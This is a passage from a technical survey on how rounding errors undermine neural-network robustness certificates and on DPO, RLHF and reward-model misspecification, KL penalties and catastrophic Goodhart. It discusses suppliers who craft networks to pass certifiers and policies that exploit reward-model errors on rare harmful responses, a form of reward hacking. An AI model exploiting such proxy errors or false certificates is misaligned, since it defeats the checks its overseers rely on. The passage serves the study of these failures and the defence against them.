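| Model | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
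| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The penalty for allowing for rounding is small except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the radius, so the allowance is large compared with Lε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers.

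The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On the adversarial models it certified nothing at the standard radii.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, although its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified program. The theory requires activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It doesn't cover low-precision accelerators, specialized hardware routines or operations that a library fuses for speed. In the experiments, the networks ran one operation at a time on an ordinary processor, which is not how most people run large networks.

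### Does it matter in practice?

Rounding seems to be a minor risk for an honestly trained network in single precision. On MNIST, a check that assumed exact arithmetic certified 95.74% of the test images, and Murray's stricter check confirmed 95.50%, so nearly all of the original certificates also held for the program. The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the certified share fell from 46.12% to 32.95% even with measurements. For the roughly 13% of images that lost certification, there is neither a counterexample nor a proof that the program is safe.

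This evidence comes from fairly small networks in single precision. In half precision, Murray found counterexamples at radii of up to 0.009. These radii are thousands of times larger than in single precision and only about 16 times smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 radius. The search at standard radii used single precision, so it doesn't show that rounding is harmless in the lower-precision formats many accelerators use.

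Rounding matters much more when the weights come from someone the user doesn't trust. Jia and Rinard give the example of a verifier that decides whether to accept an outside network. Its proofs must hold up against a supplier who knows how the verifier works, and a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic can't be used to tell Murray's honest models from the adversarial ones. This is a serious weakness, because users need a certificate most when they have no other reason to trust the supplier.

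### Verifying the code

Another approach is to verify the program itself, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew in advance whether most of the programs were safe, and used existing neural-network verifiers to determine whether the rest were. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the software verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average, gave a wrong one in 3%, and reached no conclusion in the rest.

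The verifier CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but reported errors in 121 safe programs. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 programs. On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the programs that contained single layers, but under 10% in every category of whole networks. Networks with 64 to 512 neurons were the largest they could handle, whereas specialized verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle more than a million neurons for some properties.

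Progress has been uneven. After an early version of the benchmark appeared, ESBMC's developers reduced its wrong answers from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 programs and gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave none.

The benchmark also showed that a real-number verifier can report a danger that the program doesn't have. Manino and colleagues took 208 cases in which verifiers had found counterexamples and translated them into C. In two of these cases, none of the counterexamples worked in the C program.

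In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to keep the verified network and the running one consistent from the start by storing a single definition of the network in Lean, a proof-checking language. Their system can interpret this definition with exact numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals. This helps to prevent conversion mistakes, such as a verifier treating the edges of an image differently than the deployed program does. However, TorchLean's fast routines for graphics processors remain outside the proof, so users have to trust them.

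### Networks that use whole numbers

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids many of these problems by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so the computer can add the multiples as integers. In 32-bit integers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in any order. Multiplication may still need rounding, but developers can specify how and when it happens. Jia and Rinard suggest making the steps larger than twice any possible implementation error, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error.

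Verifiers for such networks need different methods. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that a verifier can process fixed-point numbers bit by bit, carrying digits as in written addition, but must first align floating-point numbers to the same scale. Even so, the paper shows that verification needs only polynomial memory if the floating-point format's exponent has a fixed width, although it may still take exponential time.

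Converting a trained network to fixed point changes its weights and can reduce its accuracy. The converted network is a new approximation, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. Developers can instead verify the converted network directly. For binarized networks, which restrict weights and activations to two values, Jia and Rinard report that verification is sound and complete.

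## Direct preference optimization when the ideal policy is out of reach

The derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method for training from human preferences, assumes that a policy can be any distribution over responses. When the network can't represent the ideal policy, training with DPO can lower the reward it should raise, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

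### From the ideal policy to a loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the two-stage training described at the start. Once developers have a reward model r, they train a policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response to prompt x drawn from π, and β again sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without the safety score, the earlier formula for the best policy in constrained training becomes

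π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective turns it, for each prompt, into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum, provided that developers can choose any distribution for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this condition in an appendix, which derives the formula for "a general non-parametric policy class".

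DPO uses the formula in reverse. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward advantage of 1 then means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time. Because only the difference in rewards matters, Z(x) cancels, and π\* alone determines every preference probability. Rafailov and colleagues put the network π_θ in the place of π\* and minimize the average of

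−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where y_w is the response people preferred and y_l is the other one. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the network's implicit reward. Developers no longer need a separate reward model, and they don't have to generate new responses during training.

Replacing π\* with π_θ is the step that requires a class containing every distribution. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the change of variables doesn't restrict which rewards the method can learn. They prove that any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, is the implicit reward of some distribution. The theorem is correct, but the network may be unable to represent that distribution.

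### Two different projections

When the network cannot represent π\*, the best policy it can represent under the rewritten objective is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π\*, averaged over prompts. RLHF finds this policy if both its reward model and its optimizer are exact.

DPO finds a different one, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved. With unlimited labels, it selects the implicit reward that minimizes

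Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( p\*(x, y, y′) ‖ p̂(x, y, y′) ).

Here n is the number of comparisons between y and y′ in the data, p\* is the true probability that people prefer y to y′, and p̂ is the implicit reward's prediction of p\*. The result holds because the expected loss equals this sum plus a term that doesn't depend on the network.

If the policy class contains π\*, both projections return it. Otherwise they can return different policies, because they weight errors differently. The RLHF projection gives more weight to responses that the trained policy produces often. The DPO projection gives more weight to pairs that people compared often, which depends on how the data was collected.

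### Three responses

An example from Gopalan and colleagues shows how much the weights can matter. There is one prompt with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each of them a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter t and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to

(e^t, e^(−t), 1).

When β is 10, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of response 1 against response 3 by e^0.1 and the odds of response 2 against response 3 by e^0.2. No value of t does both, because any t that raises the first odds lowers the second.

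Now suppose that almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards by 10t, so DPO sets t = 0.1. This fits those comparisons perfectly but makes the best response less likely.

| Policy (β = 10) | t | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
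| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all comparisons | −0.04 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
| Best policy in the class | −0.05 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| Ideal policy, outside the class | – | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 2.07 |

RLHF with an exact reward model and optimizer can't select a policy whose reward is below 2.00, the reward of the reference policy. The reference policy is in the class and has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy RLHF selects must have a reward minus penalty of at least 2.00. Since the penalty can't be negative, that policy's reward must also be at least 2.00.

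With more data of the same kind, DPO would still set t = 0.1, but a different mix of comparisons would help. If people compared only responses 1 and 2, DPO would set t = −0.05, which is almost exactly right. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction when more than about 65% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Poor coverage can't explain this error, since the reference policy produces all three responses equally often.

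The differences in the table are small because a β of 10 keeps every policy close to the reference. At β = 0.1, the default value that Rafailov and colleagues used, the same data lead DPO to t = 10. The resulting policy gives response 1 almost every time and has an expected reward of 2.00, while the best policy in the class almost always gives response 2 and has an expected reward of 3.00.

### When the reward measures harmlessness

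Lost reward is a safety problem if the reward measures how harmless a response is. Suppose the prompt asks for help with a crime. Response 1 gives vague hints, response 2 refuses and response 3 gives full instructions. In the table, DPO shifts probability to the hints, mainly from the refusal, and leaves the full instructions almost as likely as before.

Testing the model on new comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal this error, because the implicit reward correctly predicts that people prefer hints to full instructions 73% of the time. The error shows up only in comparisons with the refusal or in the responses the model gives. DPO also lacks the separate safety limit that constrained training adds, which could signal a problem.

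*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same class of policies in an example where the loss is larger. Responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 12, response 3 has a reward of 0, β is 1, and t can be anything from −2 to 2. If only response 3 is harmful, the best policy in the class has t at either −2 or 2 and gives the harmful response 12% of the time.

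DPO stays at t = 0 and gives the harmful response 33% of the time. Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push t up, those between 2 and 3 push it down equally hard, and those between 1 and 2 pull it to zero because the two are equally good. Gopalan and colleagues call a closely related example "degenerate" because it depends on this symmetry. In their own example, which doesn't depend on it, DPO makes the policy worse.

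### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

RLHF's reward model is also a network, so it can be misspecified too. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the ideal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the ideal policy |
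| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can be better |

The third row reverses the roles of the policy and the reward model in the earlier example. The policy can now be any distribution, but the reward model must score response 3 halfway between responses 1 and 2. If the true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, the best fit scores all three the same, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO bypasses the reward model and finds the ideal policy.

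In the last row, both methods produce the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly. A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee that RLHF does better. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the additional reward function fits the preferences better than the others but is twice as large as the true one, so the policy moves too far from the reference.

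A developer can't tell from the table which row applies. Reward models are often smaller than policies, which might suggest that the reward model is the weak point. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

But they also argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model does. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probability for that word must reflect the rewards of all possible continuations. The ideal adjustment to a word's probability depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the continuations the reference policy might write. This average can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

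### Learning from limited data

Shi and colleagues also found a difference between reward modeling and DPO that remains when neither class is misspecified. In their example, responses have two tokens, and the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. A reward model can take advantage of this, but DPO has to learn a value for the first token that includes what may follow it, and that value can depend on all d features.

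When only k of d features matter, a reward model trained on n comparisons has a squared error in reward differences of at most k log(d)/n, ignoring constants, while DPO's error is at least d/n. With 10,000 features, of which 100 matter, and 100 million comparisons, these bounds are about 0.000009 and 0.0001.

The smaller figure requires fitting the reward model with the best set of k features, which is generally infeasible to compute for large problems. For a practical method, the bound is √(k log(d)/n), or about 0.003 here, which is worse than DPO's. The practical method's bound is always worse when n is at least about d², which is also the condition for the lower limit on DPO's error to apply. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for an ideal way of fitting reward models but leaves open whether the usual ways share it.

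The experiments offer some support for the practical claim. Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO. When data were scarce, the reward models learned people's preferences better than the DPO models did, both about which response was better overall and about which was safer.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

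Online DPO generates responses with the current policy, obtains new preference labels and continues training. This changes the weights in the projection, so it can correct an unlucky mix of comparisons. Suppose the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, with the same class of policies and t again between −2 and 2. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO moves t to the end of its range, where the policy gives the best response 87% of the time. Ordinary DPO stops at 59%, as does RLHF if its reward model has the same limitations as the policy.

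However, new comparisons can't enlarge the class. In the example with rewards 12, 12 and 0, online DPO returns to t = 0 from any starting point because the opposing comparisons still cancel out. This happens even with a sampling method designed to make DPO's updates resemble those of RLHF.

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with language models, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak or when both were.

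The ranking matches the theory in an experiment where the reward was for harmlessness. But freezing layers also changes how easily a network trains, and the experiment didn't measure how far the ideal policy was from either class. Even when neither model was weakened, RLHF gained an advantage as the researchers increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 4. They attribute this to online DPO's loss, which matches the RLHF objective less closely when rewards are large.

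### A repair with extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response, so that the policy alone no longer has to fit every preference. The offsets can account only for parts of the reward that wouldn't change the RLHF solution.

In the three-response example, subtracting 1 from every reward gives (1, 2, 0), which changes no preferences. This splits into two parts:

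(1, 2, 0) = (−½, ½, 0) + (3/2, 3/2, 0).

The policy can express the first part, with βt = −½. The second part rewards responses 1 and 2 equally, so it doesn't push t in either direction from a uniform starting point. AuxDPO assigns this second part to the offsets. At β = 10, t is therefore −0.05, regardless of how often people compared each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

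The argument treats the policy's log-probabilities as linear in its parameters and the KL penalty as quadratic. Both approximations become accurate as β grows, because the policy then stays close to the reference. At β = 10, the exact optimum is t = −0.053, so the approximation error is small. In the paper's test of the example, whose results correspond to β = 1, the expected reward started at 2.00. DPO reached t = 0.40 and lowered the reward to 1.90, while AuxDPO reached t = −0.50 and raised it to 2.20. The exact optimum is about t = −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42.

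AuxDPO outperformed DPO on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When it was trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also reserved more memory, about 81 gibibytes on most of the graphics processors compared with about 26 for DPO.

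The theorem probably doesn't explain these gains. It uses an offset for every possible response to every prompt, which is far more offsets than the model has parameters, so many combinations of offsets leave the RLHF solution unchanged. In practice, only responses in the training data have offsets. The full preference data set has about 340,000 pairs, so an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 10,000 parameters per response. With so many parameters, the only offsets that satisfy the condition exactly on the data will usually be all zeros, which is ordinary DPO.

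The implementation for large models avoids this outcome by enforcing the condition only loosely, one batch at a time, and adding a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets may therefore help for another reason, such as stopping the model from fitting individual comparisons too closely. The language-model experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants but not with RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO came closer to the RLHF solution.

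*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) addresses other kinds of misspecification. Its method estimates how often people would prefer a policy's responses to those of the reference policy. The estimate converges to the true value if either the model of human preferences or the estimate of the reference policy is correct. It can therefore still converge when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the method doesn't expand the set of policies the network can express.

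Their objective also brings back the assumption that the policy is unrestricted. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that wins most often also has the highest expected reward, provided it can give the best response to every prompt. Training a restricted policy may require choosing between many narrow wins and a few large gains in reward.

### How misspecified are real language models?

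A language model can't represent every policy, as the earlier count of parameter settings showed for a 3-billion-parameter model. But that count doesn't show whether a model can represent the ideal policy under human preferences, and none of these studies measured the distance to it.

The first experiments with DPO give little sign of a problem. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with RLHF trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for the second stage. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of forum posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons.

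In another test, where models wrote film reviews and the true reward was known, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. Shi and colleagues cite this result as a case of RLHF losing because of a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, since PPO also lost when given the true reward. Exact optimization of the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO, so PPO must have fallen well short of the optimum. PPO's optimization error reduced reward more here than any misspecification in DPO did.

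*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that, in tests on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the implicit reward model consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that the two types can share the same data, loss and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit reward model still tends to generalize worse, especially when the wording of responses changes.

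Researchers disagree about why implicit rewards generalize poorly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes that checking a response is often easier than producing one, so a simple reward model can be learned from fewer examples and then used to guide the search for a policy. Razin and colleagues dispute this explanation because a language model can judge a response without being able to write it.

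The best evidence that limited capacity matters comes from experiments that restrict it. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained, from a small adapter in the last layer to the whole network. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was particularly clear when they trained only the last layer or the adapter, as one would expect if misspecification were the cause. But the advantage often remained when they trained the whole network, where misspecification should matter least.

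A large model's errors are likely to be on responses that hardly appear in the data. The network has thousands of parameters for every response in the data, so it can probably match almost any pattern of preferences among those responses. In the three-response example, DPO also fits the comparison it is trained on perfectly but goes wrong on response 2, which hardly appears in the data.

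## Optimizing a reward model that is accurate on average

The reward models used in RLHF can have the same weakness on rare responses as DPO. Researchers have worked out how accurate a reward model must be for developers to optimize it safely, and this depends mainly on the rarest responses. The usual KL penalty helps with these less than one might expect.

### Error and regret

Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarizes a 2025 conference paper written with five colleagues. They compare the error of a reward model with the regret of the policy that is optimal for it:

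error = E_D |R̂ − R| / (R_max − R_min)

regret = (J_max − J) / (J_max − J_min)

R is the true reward, R̂ is the learned one, and the average is taken over the training distribution D. J is the policy's expected total true reward, and regret is the shortfall in J, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Lukas and colleagues call D safe, for a given ε and L, if every reward model with error at most ε leads to regret below L.

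If D includes every combination of state and action, it is safe for some ε above zero. It is enough that

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × ((J_max − J_min)/(R_max − R_min)) × D_min × L,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest combination. For a single prompt, the right-hand side reduces to D_min × L/√2.

Suppose the prompt asks how to build a bomb. A refusal has a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer has 0. A harmful answer can be written in an odd style, such as Lukas's example of replacing every space with a cat emoji. In the training data, 50% of responses are refusals, 49.99% ordinary harmful answers and 0.01% harmful answers in the odd style. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the formula requires an error below 0.000007.

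Now suppose the reward model is exact except that it gives the odd style a score of 1.1. Its average error is only 0.00011, but the policy that maximizes its score always gives the harmful answer, so the regret is 1. In this example, any average error below 0.0001 would be safe, because the model has to overrate the odd style by at least 1 to score it as high as a refusal. The general bound is stricter because a rare response may be only slightly worse than the best one, in which case a small overestimate is enough to make the policy choose it.

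For a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than ε of the data. With ε = 0.01, one harmful style that accounts for less than 1% of the data makes the distribution unsafe. If there are 101 harmful styles, at least one must fall below 1% whatever data the developers collect, so every distribution is unsafe.

Lukas stresses that these are worst cases. The definition counts a distribution as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. A real network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in English may well penalize the same instructions with emoji too. Lukas calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses, and leaves open how much they explain about failures such as jailbreaks. When there is no penalty,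 the paper also gives an exact test for safe distributions, a set of linear inequalities. But these depend on the true reward, so the test is practical only in toy problems.

### Adding a KL penalty

The KL-regularized optimum weights the reference policy's probabilities by exp(R̂/β), so a rare response needs a higher score before the policy chooses it often. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reference policy refuses half the time, gives the ordinary harmful answer almost all the rest of the time, and uses the odd style once in a million responses. If the reward model scores the odd style at 2.53 and is otherwise exact, the optimal policy uses that style 90% of the time, even though the reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.0000025.

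If the odd style were a thousand times rarer, its score would need to be only 0.69 higher to have the same effect, and the measured error would be almost 800 times smaller. As the style gets rarer, the scoring error needed grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average falls in proportion to the style's frequency.

Lukas and colleagues prove a general version for RLHF. Suppose that, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some low-reward response a small enough probability. Then the reference policy's own responses are an unsafe training distribution, even if the reward model predicts people's choices almost perfectly. Lukas expects this condition to hold for language models, which put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal, however, a small enough error in the reward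 model guarantees that the trained policy beats the reference policy.

The mistake in the example matters only because the score of 2.53 is outside the range of the true reward. If developers capped scores at 1, the odd style could not score higher than a refusal, and its probability would stay at about two in a million. A cap helps less when the right response is also rare under the reference policy.

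### How much change a KL limit allows

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, relates KL divergence to changes in reward. The main result assumes that rewards under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance σ². For every policy π,

|E_π r − E_ref r| ≤ √(2σ² KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

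With σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 8 nats (units of natural logarithm), the average reward can change by at most 4. Mroueh uses the bound mainly to limit improvement, but it also limits losses, and it applies to both the true reward and the learned one. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, σ² is at most ¼, so the loss is at most √(KL/2). This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at 2 nats, so the bound gives no guarantee from there upwards.

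A small KL limit gives little protection against rare harms. At 1 nat, a policy can give a one-in-a-million response 9.5% of the time.

Mroueh also derives bounds that carry over from a proxy reward, which developers optimize, to the true one. If the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows with distance from the reference policy, the true improvement is at most

√(2σ² KL) − δ KL\*.

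Here δ measures the overestimation, and KL\* is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. The subtracted term could explain why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true reward rises at first and then falls as optimization continues. But the formula is an upper limit on improvement, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats when n = 100. If the proxy is wrong by at most ε for every response, the true improvement is then at most about 2.7σ + 1.9ε. Under further assumptions about the tails, Mroueh also gets a lower bound on the true improvement, which would be a guarantee. However, the lower bound requires a limit on the proxy's largest error, and training controls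 only the average error.

A simpler argument uses the proxy's average error to bound the loss in true reward. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its concentrability coefficient is at most n. The true reward can therefore fall by at most n + 1 times the proxy's average error on the reference policy's responses. With n = 100 and an average error of 0.0001, that is at most about 0.01. This guarantee relies on the limit on the ratio of probabilities, which a KL limit doesn't provide. A KL limit of 3.6 nats alone would let a policy give a one-in-a-million response 31% of the time, whereas best-of-100 gives it at most 0.01% of the time.

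### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy has heavy tails. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

Suppose the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above x is 1/x³, for x above 1. A new policy increases the total probability of all responses that score above some high threshold t to 10/t, and leaves the rest in proportion. The average proxy score rises by about 15 whatever t is, because the high scores are rarer but larger when t is higher. The KL divergence is roughly

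(10/t) ln(10t²),

which is 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. With a light tail such as e^(−x), the same change would raise the score by about 10 and cost about 10 nats, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, the proxy can rise without limit while the divergence goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. At t = 1,000,000, the new policy differs from the reference on only one response in 100,000, so the true utility does not improve. The new policy can also do little additional harm if the true utility has light tails. The result mainly shows that a large rise in the proxy at a small KL divergence may be no evidence of improvement. Kwa and colleagues think the true utility would also tend to stay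 near its starting level under a larger fixed KL limit, but they support this with an informal model, not a proof.

If V and X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, the true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is essential because the optimal policy's weighting factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), and the second factor doesn't distort the distribution of V if X is independent of V. Real errors probably do depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They give an example in which errors are normally distributed for responses of middling quality (V between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks out middling responses with large errors. The paper gives the limit of V as 0 when it should be 1, but V still stays bounded, even though the errors have light tails and average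 zero at every level of quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for inputs that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy.

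This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but it concerns the scores rather than the errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails also don't prevent the kind of decline Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between error and quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

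### Coverage offline and online

DPO is offline, while RLHF is online in the sense that it measures the KL penalty on newly generated responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference changes how much coverage each method needs.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never gives response 3. The ideal policy gives response 1 with probability 0.6 and response 2 with probability 0.4. A second policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The data compare only responses 1 and 2, and both policies give these in the same 3:2 ratio, so DPO's loss is the same for both. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 are each only 0.07 lower under the second policy than under the ideal one. Yet the second policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite,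 because the reference policy never gives response 3. The policy class contains every distribution, so misspecification does not cause this failure.

RLHF would notice this, because the policy would produce response 3 during training and incur the penalty. Song and colleagues prove that if all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the divergence of the RLHF policy is at most 2R/β. The two guarantees are then:

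| Method | What the reference policy must cover | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every possible policy | Order of C_all × √ε |
| RLHF with bounded scores | Policies within 2R/β nats | Order of C_near × √ε |

C_all and C_near are the concentrability coefficients for these two sets of policies. In both rows, ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy.

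C_near is never larger than C_all, but it can still be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the RLHF policy may be up to 20 nats from the reference. A policy at that distance can make a response 485 million times as likely as the reference does, so a useful guarantee would need an ε below about 10⁻¹⁷. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is bounded, and they assume that C_near is reasonably small.

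They also propose HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on newly generated responses that need no preference labels. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarized forum posts, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the comparison summaries 50.5% of the time after training with HyPO and 44.4% after training with DPO. HyPO also reduced drift, lowering the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats, but 49 nats is still far too large for any of the bounds above to be informative.

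*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* starts from an earlier finding that offline methods cannot in general reach the optimum of online RLHF, and proves guarantees relative to a weaker benchmark.

### Attempts to correct the reward model

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to make the reward model accurate on the responses the new policy is likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to training examples that the current policy is likely to produce, and bounds the resulting estimation error. Such weights can't help with responses missing from the data, and they become very large for responses that are rare in it. Xu and colleagues clip similar weights in their doubly robust method. Clipping keeps training stable but departs from the exact estimator.

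Asking people for new comparisons can fill in missing data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the reference policy's behaviour with that of the optimal policy for the current corrected reward. It bounds total regret if the true reward is linear in known features and both policies could still be optimal given the data so far. However, according to a footnote, training may not find the optimal policy.

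In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduce one kind of misspecification. Suppose raters score every response to a difficult prompt lower, by an amount the reward model can't represent. This doesn't change which response is best, but it distorts a model trained to predict individual scores. Training on the difference between two scores for the same prompt cancels this shift. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of candidate reward functions, this removes the misspecification term from the error bound. For linear models, neither method is always better, because differences can be noisier than scores. Turning a smaller error into a regret bound still requires coverage.

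The direction of an error also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in some problems, scoring a mediocre response too high can delay training from reaching the best response, while scoring it too low can speed training up. A measure based on absolute error does not distinguish between overscoring and underscoring.

### A KL limit to an imitated policy

The bounds so far treat the reference policy as given. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where that policy is only a prediction of one that people trust.

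Suppose the trusted people never take some harmful action. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from their true behaviour never takes it either. In practice, developers have a predictor trained on those people's actions. Training makes KL(people ‖ predictor) small, so the predictor gives high probability to what people do. It may still give the harmful action a probability of 0.1%, which adds only about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the predictor then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. If the limit on divergence from the predictor is about 6.9 nats, a policy could take the harmful action every time.

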